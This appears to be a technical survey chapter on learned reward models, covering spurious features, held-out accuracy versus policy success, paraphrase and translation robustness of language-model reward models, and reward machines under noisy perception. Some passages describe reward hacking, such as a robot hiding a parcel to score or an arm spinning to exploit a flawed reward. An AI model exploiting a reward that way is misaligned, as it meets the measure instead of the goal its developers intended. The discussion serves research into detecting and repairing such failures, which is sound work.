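De Blanc's agent, which replaces its own model of the world, has one advantage over these robots. Its sensors stay the same in his models, so it can get paired data by describing one event in both ontologies. But nobody has demonstrated its goal in the new ontology, so it has no shared tasks to learn from. The robot researchers also knew what success meant in the new body, so they could score a transferred policy or reward. Without such a score, the agent can't tell whether it has run to the wrong end of the corridor.

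## Tests of learned rewards when images, objects or features change

A learned reward model usually still outputs rewards when the camera moves, an unfamiliar object appears or the background changes colour, but those rewards may no longer have much to do with the goal. The model can do well in training by measuring a *spurious feature*, one that is correlated with the goal in the training data but isn't part of it. If every parcel in the delivery robot's training videos had an orange label, the model might reward bringing anything orange to the office.

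### The right outputs from the wrong rule

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained a reward model on small greyscale images of an 11-by-11 grid. An agent has to reach a goal block in either the top-left or the bottom-right corner. The true reward is 1 when the agent covers the block and 0 otherwise. The model received the images from before and after each step and learned from the true reward, which is much cleaner than human judgements. Its outputs closely matched the true reward.

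The researchers then measured how strongly each pixel affected the output, and found that the "before" picture had little effect. This was odd, because applying the true rule requires that picture to locate the block, which is hidden once the agent covers it. They guessed that the model used a simpler rule, which was to output 0 if a goal block is visible and 1 if none is. In training, a block disappeared only when the agent covered it, so both rules gave the same output.

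The researchers confirmed the guess with hand-made pictures. When they deleted the goal block, the model's output was close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing. When they added a second block and the agent reached one of the two, the output was close to 0. With many blocks in the picture, the output was well below 0.

The wrong rule did not always cause wrong behaviour. In a new world with a block in both corners, the model's output was about 0 when the agent reached a block and slightly negative otherwise. Reaching a block still scored highest, so a new agent trained on these outputs did almost exactly as well as one trained on the true reward. But Michaud and colleagues point out that the model would fail badly in a world with an object that removes every goal block, because the agent would head for that object. Similarly, a delivery robot whose reward model had learned "no parcel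 in view" could earn its reward by pushing the parcel out of sight instead of delivering it.

The same researchers found that a reward model for the Atari game Seaquest relied mainly on the score shown on the screen. A model for Breakout relied on the ball instead, because the score shown in Breakout updates one step too late to be useful. Hiding the score made the Seaquest model's outputs noisy but did not change the Breakout model's. Yet the results of new agents fell more in Breakout (37 per cent) than in Seaquest (24 per cent). The amount of change in a reward model's output is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent will do with it.

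### High accuracy and failed policies

Researchers usually test a reward model trained on comparisons by its *held-out accuracy*, which is how often it gives the higher score to the preferred clip in pairs set aside during training. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) compared this measure with what happens when a new policy trains on the reward. For each of three simulated robot tasks, they generated 52,326 comparisons from a known true reward.

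| Task | Held-out accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards scored these failed policies higher than the successful ones, so poor policy training did not cause the failures. In most of the feeding clips, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The model had learned to reward the spoon for being further back rather than closer to the mouth, so it scored a spoon behind the patient's head even higher. In the training data for the reaching task, high rewards coincided with slightly faster joint movements, and the new policy made the arm spin.

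The held-out pairs come from the same collection of clips as the training pairs, so high accuracy on them shows only that the model ranks familiar kinds of behaviour correctly. Training pushes a policy towards whatever scores highest, which can be behaviour that none of the pairs contained, such as spinning at full speed. Higher accuracy doesn't reliably produce better policies either. When Tien and colleagues added errors to the preferences, some models with 99.5 per cent validation accuracy produced worse policies than models with 98.5 per cent.

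*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the term *reward confusion* for a reward model's reliance on spurious correlations. This is different from the problem seen in some game-playing agents, which learn the wrong goal even though the reward is correct.

A learned reward can fail even if nothing in the environment changes. In many systems, a policy trains alongside the reward model and supplies the clips that people compare. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, froze the finished reward and trained a new policy on it from scratch. On the simulated runner HalfCheetah, they trained the original policy for between one million and eight million steps, keeping the number of comparisons the same. Longer training improved the original policy but made the new one worse. They suspect that a well-trained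 policy supplies mostly good clips, so the reward model learns little about the poor behaviour that a new policy starts with. Luo and colleagues found a similar problem with discriminators.

McKinney and colleagues saw the errors directly in a small grid with two rooms, where the agent earns a reward for staying in the inner one. The original policy rarely visited the outer room, and single reward networks sometimes gave high scores to cells there. Many new policies earned almost no true reward. Averaging five networks reduced these mistaken high scores, and every new policy then did at least as well as the original.

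The only way to test whether a reward can produce the intended behaviour from scratch is to train a new policy on it, and the result can depend on how long that policy trains. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that new policies trained on its repaired rewards were near-optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in glucose monitoring, performance got worse when the new policy trained for much longer than the policy used during the repair. Testing a reward this way also requires an independent measure of success. Simulations have one, but real tasks often don't, because people usually learn a reward when they can't write one down.

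### Using people's reasons

A preference between two clips doesn't reveal what the person liked. If the preferred clip always shows a robot picking up a large red box and the other a small blue one, either size or colour could explain every choice. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents ReCouPLe, a method that also collects a short reason, such as "the cube is larger".

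A trainable network turns each clip into a list of numbers φ, and a fixed language model turns the task description into a list θ and the reason into a list ψ. The reward is the weighted sum φ · θ. ReCouPLe splits φ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

φ_reason = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ

φ_rest = φ − φ_reason

Suppose φ = (3, 4), ψ = (1, 0) and θ = (1, 1). The reason part of φ is (3, 0) and the remainder is (0, 4), so the total reward, θ·φ = 7, splits into 3 and 4. Training adjusts the network until the reason parts alone predict which clip the person preferred. One variant, ReCouPLe-EC, also pushes the remainders of the two clips towards equal rewards. The other, ReCouPLe-IC, only requires the reason parts to account for more of the difference in reward between the clips than the remainders do.

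The hardest test used two simulated tasks, pushing an object and pushing it past a wall. In the first task, the preferred clips had a blue background and the rejected clips had a grey one, and in the second the colours were reversed. The researchers then swapped the backgrounds and measured accuracy on new pairs of clips, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Method | Push | Push past a wall |
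|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preference learning, one task | 23.3% | 11.3% |
| Ordinary preference learning, several tasks | 36.7% | 22.7% |
| ReCouPLe-EC | 71.3% | 76.0% |
| ReCouPLe-IC | 79.3% | 90.0% |

Both versions of ordinary preference learning did much worse than guessing, so they were largely ranking the clips by background. ReCouPLe mostly avoided this. The split alone can't guarantee that, because the formula allows the network to encode colour in the direction labelled "larger". It probably helps that related reasons apply to both tasks while the colours are reversed, so colour cannot explain the preferences in both. The second task thus plays a similar role to the second environment in the identifiability proofs.

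ReCouPLe can work without a reason for every comparison. In a task of picking up the larger of two cubes, the researchers swapped the cubes' colours after training. Ordinary preference learning scored 54.0 per cent and ReCouPLe-EC 82.0 per cent, or 78.3 per cent when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason. Policies trained on ReCouPLe's rewards also succeeded more often than those trained on the other learned rewards. But these policies learned from a fixed set of recordings, so they had less chance to find behaviour that the reward scores too highly than they would have had by exploring freely.

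All the experiments took place in simulation, and a program generated the reasons. In the background test, the program drew them from the components of the true reward, so every reason named a real part of the goal. People may give vague, incomplete or wrong reasons, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that human reasons may be noisy or expensive to collect.

### Matching new objects to old ones

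A reward learned from packing a paintbrush has no sensible value for modelling clay. Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, leave the reward as it is and translate the new situation into one that it covers. This is the use of a state map suggested earlier. Their method builds the map in two steps:

1. A language model receives descriptions of the person's demonstrations and of ordinary robot movements in the same scenes. It summarises the difference as an intent, such as "pack art supplies".
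2. For each new object, the language model decides whether the object matters to that intent. If so, it pairs the object with a training object that plays the same role. If not, it labels the object a distractor. The robot's position and other continuous quantities stay as they are.

When the intent is "pack art supplies", clay replaces the paintbrush. Comparing images would instead match the paintbrush with a dish scrubber, and comparing words would match it with a toothbrush.

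Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four tabletop tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects. It improved on the next best method by 20 per cent in the two harder tasks, packing a backpack and filling a drawer, and by 7 per cent in the other two. The other methods matched objects by image, by wording, or with a language model that was not given the intent. The researchers scored each method by the share of trajectory pairs it ranked correctly, so these gains have the same limits as held-out accuracy. In a test with a real robot arm, they used the reward to rank four prepared movements, each with a different object, but not to guide a policy that was free to try any movement. The highest-ranked movement used the clay or, for the intent "store valuables", an iPhone.

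The result depends on how broadly the language model describes the intent. A person who packs a paintbrush might want art supplies, which include clay, or only painting supplies, which don't. Amin and colleagues note that this breadth can vary unpredictably and that GIFT doesn't yet abstain when uncertain. They also prove that, if the reward is smooth enough, the dissimilarity between the new and old states limits the translation error. But the experiments measure similarity by the language model's yes-or-no judgement, so the bound gives little protection when that judgement is wrong.

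### Separating the task from the rest of the video

*Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with changes in the picture, such as a moved camera or different lighting. Its method, DiTaR, learns from videos with written instructions. In the first stage, one network compresses a short clip into a summary, and another reconstructs the later part of the clip from the summary, the earlier part and the instruction. Because the summary is small, it tends to leave out whatever the instruction already supplies. In the second stage, the researchers freeze both networks and stop giving the instruction to the reconstruction network. A new network must extract the missing information from the video, and its output serves as the description of the task-relevant change.

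Another model learns to predict this description from the preceding frames and the instruction. If e is the prediction error at a given time, the reward is

r = exp(−e now) − exp(−e four steps ago)

The robot receives a reward when its behaviour looks more like the task in the videos than it did before. For example, if the error falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the reward is 0.82 − 0.61 = 0.21.

To test robustness, Li and colleagues changed the images but kept the robot's actions the same, and measured how much the reward changed. The table gives the percentage change for DiTaR and the range across three other methods that learn rewards from video.

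| Test | DiTaR | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| One simulated video, camera zoomed in | 1.4 | 33.5 to 314.1 |
| Simulated videos, camera shifted | 24.3 | 42.8 to 59.5 |
| Simulated videos, camera turned by 8 degrees | 28.3 | 40.9 to 55.0 |
| Real videos, camera shifted | 4.2 | 10.2 to 60.8 |
| Real videos, camera turned by 8 degrees | 4.3 | 16.1 to 34.7 |

The 1.4 per cent comes from one video of a robot pressing a button, which the researchers chose as an illustration. Over larger sets of simulated videos, DiTaR's reward changed by about a quarter, which is less than for the other methods but far from stable. DiTaR did better on real videos, perhaps because they made up 95 per cent of its training data. The other methods trained only on videos of the test tasks, so some of DiTaR's advantage may come from more varied data.

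A reward that never changed would pass all of these tests, so Li and colleagues also shuffled sections of the videos to disrupt the task itself. DiTaR's reward fell by 28.9 per cent on the simulated videos and 7.0 per cent on the real ones, which shows that it still responded to changes in the task.

New policies trained with DiTaR succeeded in 94.3 per cent of attempts on 12 simulated tasks, compared with 65.2 per cent for the best of the other methods. But every policy also received the environment's own signal for success, and policies trained on that signal alone succeeded in 56.8 per cent of attempts. DiTaR's formula resembles potential shaping because most of the differences it rewards cancel over an episode. Its reward probably helps the policy find the goal faster, while the environment's signal defines much of the goal.

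### When the ignored feature matters

ReCouPLe, GIFT and DiTaR all make the reward less sensitive to some feature, which helps only if the goal doesn't depend on that feature. When Tien and colleagues hid information about the food from the reward model in the feeding task, success fell from 97.3 to 4.0 per cent, because the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy with the same limited information and the true reward succeeded 99.0 per cent of the time, so the robot didn't need to observe the food to do the task, but the reward model needed that information to learn the goal.

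The three repairs could each produce a milder version of this failure. DiTaR treats a change as relevant if it helps to supply the information in the instruction. A cup that the robot knocks over on its way to the button is not in the instruction, so it may end up in the part of the video that the reward ignores. GIFT would count a leaking bottle of ink as an art supply and give it the paintbrush's reward. With ReCouPLe, a person who always mentions size may also care about breakage but never have had a reason to mention it.

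Demonstrations can be misleading in the same way. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe a person who teaches a robot to carry coffee and concentrates on keeping the cup upright. The cup passes a laptop at varying distances, and the trained robot later carries it too close to the laptop. Their model of the demonstrations gives each feature i a weight θᵢ in the person's goal and a level of attention βᵢ:

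P(trajectory) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ)

Here φᵢ is the feature's total over the trajectory. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects the demonstrations. If it is zero, the person may not care about the laptop (θᵢ = 0) or may not have been paying attention to it (βᵢ = 0), and more demonstrations of the same kind won't show which is true.

The robot therefore looks for features that vary about as much as they would if nobody were trying to control them. It names these features and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, this method recovered the person's reward better than random requests or collecting more data. In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have the robot show two movements that differ in the uncertain feature and ask which is better. In simulation, a version of this method improved on standard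 methods by up to 30.8 per cent when few questions were asked.

Both methods use a language model to filter out irrelevant features beforehand. In the follow-up, those features start with weights close to zero, and when the robot tells people what to focus on, it assumes that their answers give no information about other features. If the language model wrongly filters out the laptop, people's answers cannot correct the error.

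### Teaching a robot a missing feature

Sometimes a robot's list of features doesn't include the one that matters. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) tests a robot that starts with a few features and is corrected by a person pushing its arm. If no weighting of the existing features explains the push, the robot treats a feature as missing and asks for *feature traces*. To give traces for "close to the laptop", the person places the arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance is comfortable, then repeats this in other directions.

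The feature should fall steadily along each trace, so every pair of states in a trace provides a comparison. A trace of 39 states, the average in the experiments, gives 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 comparisons. A network learns the feature from these comparisons. The robot then adds the feature to the reward with an initial weight of zero and uses the original push to estimate the right weight.

The researchers tried this on a real robot arm, using three tasks that each had one feature missing. The resulting rewards were closer to the true ones than rewards learned from full demonstrations, even though the demonstrations contained more data. Twelve people new to the method also taught usable features in a simulator. All of them had a technical background, and the researchers told them which feature to teach, so the study doesn't show whether people can identify a missing feature on their own. Bobu and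 colleagues say that something as abstract as comfort may be hard to teach this way.

New features can also be spurious. The network had trouble learning from the arm's position and orientation together because the two were correlated, so the researchers used only one or the other for each feature. Objects that stand side by side cause a similar problem, since moving the arm away from a laptop also moves it away from a cup next to it. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) tested this case in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*. None of their models could learn from arm movements that only the laptop mattered. When they kept the robot's motion fixed and moved the laptop instead, one model learned approximately the right feature, two others learned to avoid too large an area, and the method of Bobu and colleagues still failed.

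They also taught a feature that matters only in some circumstances, which was to avoid the laptop when carrying an open cup but not a closed one. Two models learned to ignore the laptop almost perfectly when the cup was closed. The researchers provided all the traces themselves and have not yet run a user study. They also labeled each object as open or closed, so the models had to learn that the label mattered but did not have to discover the property.

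A new feature can only be a function of what the robot already receives as input. For example, traces would not help the delivery robot tell its carpet from the rubber mat with the same rolling resistance. The robot would need another sensor, or someone would have to mark the carpet on its map.

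## Tests of language-model reward models on reworded and translated text

For a language model, the state is text. Rewording that text is similar to swapping the delivery robot's camera, because the reward model's input changes while the content stays the same. Changing the format or language also preserves the content but alters the input more.

### How a reward model scores an answer

Developers usually start from a *base model*, a language model that has already learned from a large body of text, and add a component that outputs a single number. The result is a function R(x, y), the score of answer y to prompt x. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, one that people preferred (y_w) and one that they rejected (y_l). The loss for each pair is

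loss = −log σ(R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The σ term is the formula that Christiano and colleagues used for video clips. The loss is 0.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points higher and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. As with the clips, the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, which matters when one model scores several languages.

Developers can use the finished reward model to train a language model or to pick the highest-scoring of many generated answers, a method called *best-of-n*.

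### A paraphrase that flips the preference

An example from Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, has the prompt "Name two animal species that live in the ocean." The preferred answer is "Dolphin and shark." The rejected answer lists sharks, whales and dolphins, which is one animal too many. In the paraphrased version, the prompt asks for two species that "inhabit the sea", the preferred answer becomes "Shark and dolphin", and the rejected answer lists the same three animals in a new sentence. With invented scores, a flip could look like this:

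| Version | Score of the two-animal answer | Score of the three-animal answer | Predicted chance that people prefer two animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 | 1.2 | 69% |
| Paraphrase | 1.5 | 1.8 | 43% |

Neither score change alone would reverse the order, but together they do. This flip is an error because the prompt still asks for two animals and only one answer complies. If the new prompt had asked for three animals, the same flip would have been correct. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) defines a flip as an error only if people would rank the answers the same way before and after the change.

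### Twenty-eight ways to change a text

Wu and colleagues applied 28 transformations to RewardBench, a standard collection of about 3,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. Not every transformation suits every prompt. Some follow fixed templates, such as adding quotation marks or encoding the prompt in a simple cipher. Others imitate everyday noise, including typos, paraphrases by a language model, and translation into Spanish and back. The rest target code, mathematics or safety.

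The tests covered seven reward models that output scores and three language models that choose between two answers. The table shows how often one model of each kind ranked the better answer first, before and after the change. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Change | Skywork-Reward, 8 billion parameters | Skywork-Critic, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92 → 91 | 93 → 92 |
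| A letter missing from 30% of words | 91 → 88 | 92 → 90 |
| Paraphrase | 91 → 75 | 92 → 82 |
| Lookalike letters from other alphabets | 90 → 59 | 92 → 59 |
| Answer formats swapped in mathematics | 95 → 73 | 97 → 83 |
| "# bad" after each line of correct code, "# good" after each line of faulty code | 93 → 22 | 99 → 42 |

Answer formatting explains the mathematics result. In RewardBench, every correct solution puts its final answer in a typeset box, and every wrong one puts it under an "Answer" heading. A reward model can score well by recognising the box, much as the robots' reward models relied on spurious features. Swapping the formats lowered accuracy, but not below 50 per cent, so the models were also using the mathematics.

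Some of the other drops may be partly justified, because the changes can make an answer worse. For example, converting text to speech and back turned "Dolphin and shark" into "Dolphin in Shark". Swapping in lookalike letters is a cleaner test because a human reader sees no difference.

RM-Bench, a benchmark described in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), separates format from content more systematically. Each answer comes in a short version, a detailed version, and a detailed version with formatting. The benchmark pairs every version of the correct answer with every version of the wrong one. A reward model that relies on length or formatting does well when the correct answer is more elaborate and badly when the wrong answer is more elaborate.

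A reward model can also get worse without changing its rankings. If its predicted probability for the preferred answer falls from 95 to 55 per cent, it still ranks the answers correctly but barely distinguishes them. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) therefore measure the fall in this probability under ten kinds of realistic change and test whether the fall could be due to chance.

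### Training the model to score paraphrases alike

To repair the problem, Wu and colleagues trained a reward model on answers with numerical quality ratings s. They had a language model paraphrase each answer y into ỹ, and they penalised any gap between the two scores:

loss = (R(x, y) − s)² + α(R(x, y) − R(x, ỹ))²

They set α to 10. Suppose an answer has a rating of 4, and the model scores it 3.8 but scores its paraphrase 3. The loss is 0.04 + 10 × 0.64 = 6.44, and nearly all of it comes from the difference between the two scores.

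| Type of prompt | Standard training, original → changed text | With the paraphrase penalty, original → changed text |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 90.5 → 82.6 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 → 54.1 | 66.4 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 78.9 → 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

The penalty reduced the drop in accuracy on transformed text in every category, but it also lowered accuracy somewhat on the original text. On safety prompts, which the training data did not cover, the model trained with the penalty was less accurate on both original and transformed text. Oddly, the penalty did little for paraphrases in two categories. The drop from paraphrasing shrank only from 6.6 to 6.4 points in difficult chat, and it grew from 4.9 to 5.5 points in reasoning. In those categories, the penalty helped mostly with transformations the model had never trained on.

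The repaired model was also more useful for choosing answers. A language model judged answers that the repaired model had selected, or that a model trained on its selections had written. It preferred them to answers obtained with standard training in up to 59 per cent of comparisons. The same language model had written the paraphrases, so a human evaluation would be more convincing.

### Newer tests of rewording

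*Preference Instability in Reward Models* searches for paraphrases that make a reward model reverse its ranking of two answers. A program finds the words that most influence each answer's score, GPT-4o rewrites them without changing the meaning, and the process repeats until the ranking reverses. In one case, a user writes that getting drunk makes them feel better. The preferred answer suggests breathing exercises instead, and the rejected one expresses pleasure that the user enjoys alcohol. After the rewrite, the preferred answer gives the same advice in a breezier tone, opening with "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to", and the reward model ranks it below the other. Because the program keeps searching until it succeeds, these results show that such reversals exist, but not how often ordinary rewording causes them.

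The paper's repair adds a learned correction to the reward model's score without changing the model itself. The correction uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the model's internal activity as a long list of numbers, most of them zero. For a recent Skywork model, the correction restored the right order in only 20.5 per cent of the paraphrases that had flipped the model's ranking on harmful behaviour, and 51.7 per cent of those on factual questions. These figures rose to 81.3 and 92.3 per cent respectively when the researchers had caused the flip by attaching a warning to the good answer and a reassurance to the bad one. But a warning that an answer may be misleading arguably changes its meaning, so those flips are less clearly errors.

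Rewording does not always change a reward model's preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) used a language model to rewrite every answer in its benchmark and found that the reward models' preferences persisted. It did not search for wordings that would flip them.

A reward model that ignored the prompt would pass any test that only reworded the prompt, so a good test must also change the prompt's meaning. For *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) wrote four answers in different styles for each task, then four prompts that each made a different answer the right one. For example, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery and another for an explanation suited to teenagers. Each prompt comes in three wordings, which should all produce the same ranking. Reward models can overreact to rewording and still miss a change in meaning. The best of the 24 tested picked the right answer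 only 49.27 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

The same problem affects robots that are given goals in words. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) had models score each robot movement under several wordings of its instruction. When the wording switched between describing the action and describing the goal, some general-purpose models switched between "success" and "failure" on more than half of the movements. Models trained specifically to score robots were much more consistent.

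### Using a reward in another language

Collecting human preferences in every language is expensive, so Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, trained a reward model on judgements in one language and used it to improve a language model's answers in another. They tested this on summaries in six languages and conversation in three. For some of the language pairs, native or advanced speakers compared the new answers with the language model's original ones. The speakers preferred the new answers, at best, in more than 70 per cent of cases, where 50 per cent would mean no improvement. Evaluations using GPT-4 and another large language model covered more pairs and gave broadly similar results.

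A reward model trained in a different language sometimes worked better than one trained in the same language. The researchers suspect that each reward model has quirks, such as giving certain words higher scores, and that a language model writing in another language rarely uses those words and so cannot exploit the quirks. English was generally a good source language, and *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024) also found that English preference data transferred well.

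The method assumes that the base model understands both languages and that a good answer remains good in translation, which may not hold for questions about local customs. The method also only has to compare answers in the same language. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, compared scores across languages by giving four reward models and four prompted language models the same prompts and answers in 23 languages. Languages with less text on the web tended to get higher scores, and English got the lowest average from the reward models.

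On safety prompts, one reward model ranked pairs of answers correctly 93 per cent of the time in English and 87 per cent in Ukrainian. But with a single pass mark for all languages, it accepted 23 per cent of the English answers and 67 per cent of the Ukrainian ones. One prompt asked why free speech leads to hate speech. In both languages, the model correctly ranked the answer that challenged this premise above the one that accepted it. However, the worse answer failed in English, with a score of −4.51, and passed in Ukrainian, with +3.57.

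The pairwise loss allows this kind of error because it doesn't change when both scores in a pair rise by the same amount. The loss can't be the whole explanation, since the prompted language models, which gave ratings from 1 to 5, showed a similar shift. Zhou and colleagues found that scores tended to be higher in languages where the text was less predictable to the model, but this did not explain all of the difference either.

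Subtracting a fixed amount for each language reduced the gap in acceptance rates by 60.9 per cent on average. But the correction requires knowing the language. When the researchers wrapped Hindi content in English, a language detector labelled 44 per cent of the prompts as English, and the acceptance rate rose from 50 to 75 per cent.

The direction of the bias may depend on how the test is set up. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) found that some reward models favoured English answers when the prompt stayed in one language and only the answer's language changed.

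### The same preferences on a different base model

Changing a reward model's base model changes the internal representation in which it learns its goal, even if the text and the human preferences stay the same. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested the effect by having reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Among ten existing reward models, those built on Meta's Llama ranked words about achievement and independence relatively high, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships. In an earlier comparison of two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, the top answer was a variant of "Freedom" for the Llama-based model and "Love" for the Gemma-based one.

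Existing reward models differ in many ways, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own on both bases, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the difference between the two shrank early in training and then levelled off without disappearing. In runs with another dataset, roughly 100,000 pairs were needed to offset the difference, but that many did not close the gap between either base and a third, Qwen.

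This is good evidence that the base model matters, because the controlled runs rule out differences in the preference data as the cause. It fits Skalse and colleagues' remark that a learner's inductive bias determines what the data leave open. For example, people's choices between chatbot answers rarely reveal whether they value love above freedom. But the main tests used one-word answers, so they are weaker evidence of how often the base model would change the ranking of two ordinary paragraphs.

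### Checking that two texts mean the same

Every test of rewording or translation depends on the meaning staying the same, and researchers have not always checked this thoroughly. Wu and colleagues made only small-scale manual checks of their automatic paraphrases. Zhou and Li filtered theirs by a computed similarity score and inspected a random fifth of the benchmark by hand. For the multilingual test, Zhou and colleagues say that professional human translators produced the translations, whereas *mR3* (2025) describes the same benchmark's prompts as Google Translate output that people then filtered. If some translations are poor, part of the difference in scores could reflect a real difference in quality.

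A bilingual reader could settle that question by reading both versions. These tests are easier than a change of ontology because people understood both texts before anyone built the reward model, so they can say which scores are wrong. When the agent that counted diamonds by their type-6 tokens changes its model to protons and neutrons, it has no such reader to consult, and even someone who knows both theories could not look up whether carbon-14 counts.

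## Goals written in symbols and read off through noisy perception

A designer can also write a goal in symbols such as "coffee" and "office" and have a separate program recognise them in the robot's surroundings. If the robot's camera changes, the rule that connects the symbols can stay the same. But someone may have to rebuild the *grounding* of each symbol, which is the link between the symbol and the perceptions that count as instances of it.

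### A machine for fetching coffee

Suppose the delivery robot has to fetch coffee and then go to the office. Arriving at the office should earn a reward only if the robot has already picked up coffee, so a reward function that sees only the robot's current cell cannot express the goal. A *reward machine* adds the missing memory. It is an automaton with a finite number of states of its own, and it moves between them as symbols become true:

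| Machine state | Symbol that is true | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet | coffee | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee yet | anything else | No coffee yet | 0 |
| Has coffee | office | Done | 1 |
| Has coffee | anything else | Has coffee | 0 |

To run the machine, the robot needs a *labelling function*, which takes each step (the old state, the action and the new state) and returns the set of symbols that are true. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari et al., 2026) gives an example on a 12 by 9 grid. The agent steps left onto a coffee cell, steps back to the right and goes down twice to the office. Counting the starting position, the labels are nothing, coffee, nothing, nothing, office. The machine moves to "has coffee" at the second label and to "done" at the fifth, where it gives a reward of 1. The paper's full machine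 also has a failure state, which it enters if the agent steps on a forbidden cell.

The reward depends on the past, but one extra variable, the machine's state, captures everything relevant about the past. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore works if the policy takes both the robot's cell and the machine's state as input.

### What carries over to a new camera

If the building manager installs the mirrored camera, the table above stays the same and only the labelling function needs repair. Parts of the labelling function may also be reusable after other changes. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* that learned detectors can in principle be used in new environments and with new reward machines, as long as the symbols stay the same.

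However, the machine does not check the grounding. Any labelling function turns it into a reward function, including one that mistakes the recycling bin for the coffee counter. With no grounding at all, the symbols in the goal have no meaning. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a boss who says "get the *dax*, then throw away the *blick*". The worker knows the order of the two tasks but cannot start either.

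A bad enough grounding can make the goal impossible to express. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022) describes a workspace of two rows of five cells. The real office is in the bottom row, but faulty sensors also label the cell above it as an office. Suppose the robot has coffee and has reached the upper cell. The next label is "office" whether it waits there for a step or moves down into the real office. Only moving down should earn a reward, but the labels are identical, so no reward machine that reads them can tell the two choices apart.

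### Why noise hides part of the state

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses agents that cannot access the true labels when they act. The main example is a mining robot that has to dig up gold and take it to a depot. The robot always knows which cell it is in, but it cannot reliably distinguish gold from worthless iron pyrite, so after a dig it does not know whether the reward machine has moved from "no gold" to "has gold".

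They prove that such a task is equivalent to a *partially observable* Markov decision process, in which the agent has to act without seeing the full state. Here, the full state consists of the world's state and the machine's state. Noise in the labels hides the machine's state even when the robot always knows its own position.

A second theorem shows that replacing the detector does not change which behaviour is best. The detector computes its output from the agent's observations, so it cannot add information to them, though a good detector makes the best behaviour much easier to learn. True labels, however, can reveal something the agent cannot observe. In one example, the world is in one of two states that look the same, and the agent earns a reward whenever it takes the action that matches the state. The agent can only guess unless it has the true labels, which let it choose correctly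 every time.

### Keeping track of progress

The 2024 paper compares three ways of estimating the machine's state. Each passes its estimate to the policy.

*Naive* tracking treats a symbol as true if its probability is at least 0.5, and updates the machine's state accordingly. One of the pyrite cells looks like gold with probability 0.6, so a robot that digs there becomes certain that it has gold, and every later estimate builds on this mistake.

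*Independent belief updating* keeps a probability for every machine state. After each step, the new probability of machine state u is

b_new(u) = Σ b_old(u′) × P(σ)

where the sum runs over all combinations of an old machine state u′ and a set of true symbols σ that lead to u. For example, one dig in a cell that has gold with probability 0.3 moves 30 per cent of the probability from "no gold" to "has gold".

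*Temporal dependency modelling* skips the symbols and trains a model to predict the machine's state from the whole history. Such a model can learn that a second dig in the same cell adds nothing.

### False confidence from repeated looks

Independent belief updating gives the wrong probability when the robot looks at the same thing more than once. All digs in one cell bring up the same mineral, so the probability of having gold should stay at 0.3 however often the robot digs there. Independent updating instead gives 1 − 0.7^k after k digs.

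Parac and colleagues show the same effect with a coffee sensor that is right 99 per cent of the time. Only two of the 108 cells have coffee, so 100 readings of every cell would give 198 correct detections and 106 false alarms. After a single detection, the probability that the cell has coffee is therefore only 198/304, or about 0.65. If the agent stays where it is and gets the same reading again, the estimate rises anyway.

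The third case in the table comes from the 2022 paper by Li and colleagues. A household robot must make sure the chores in a kitchen are done. Each chore has a one-in-three chance of already being done, but the robot cannot see which ones are until it enters the kitchen.

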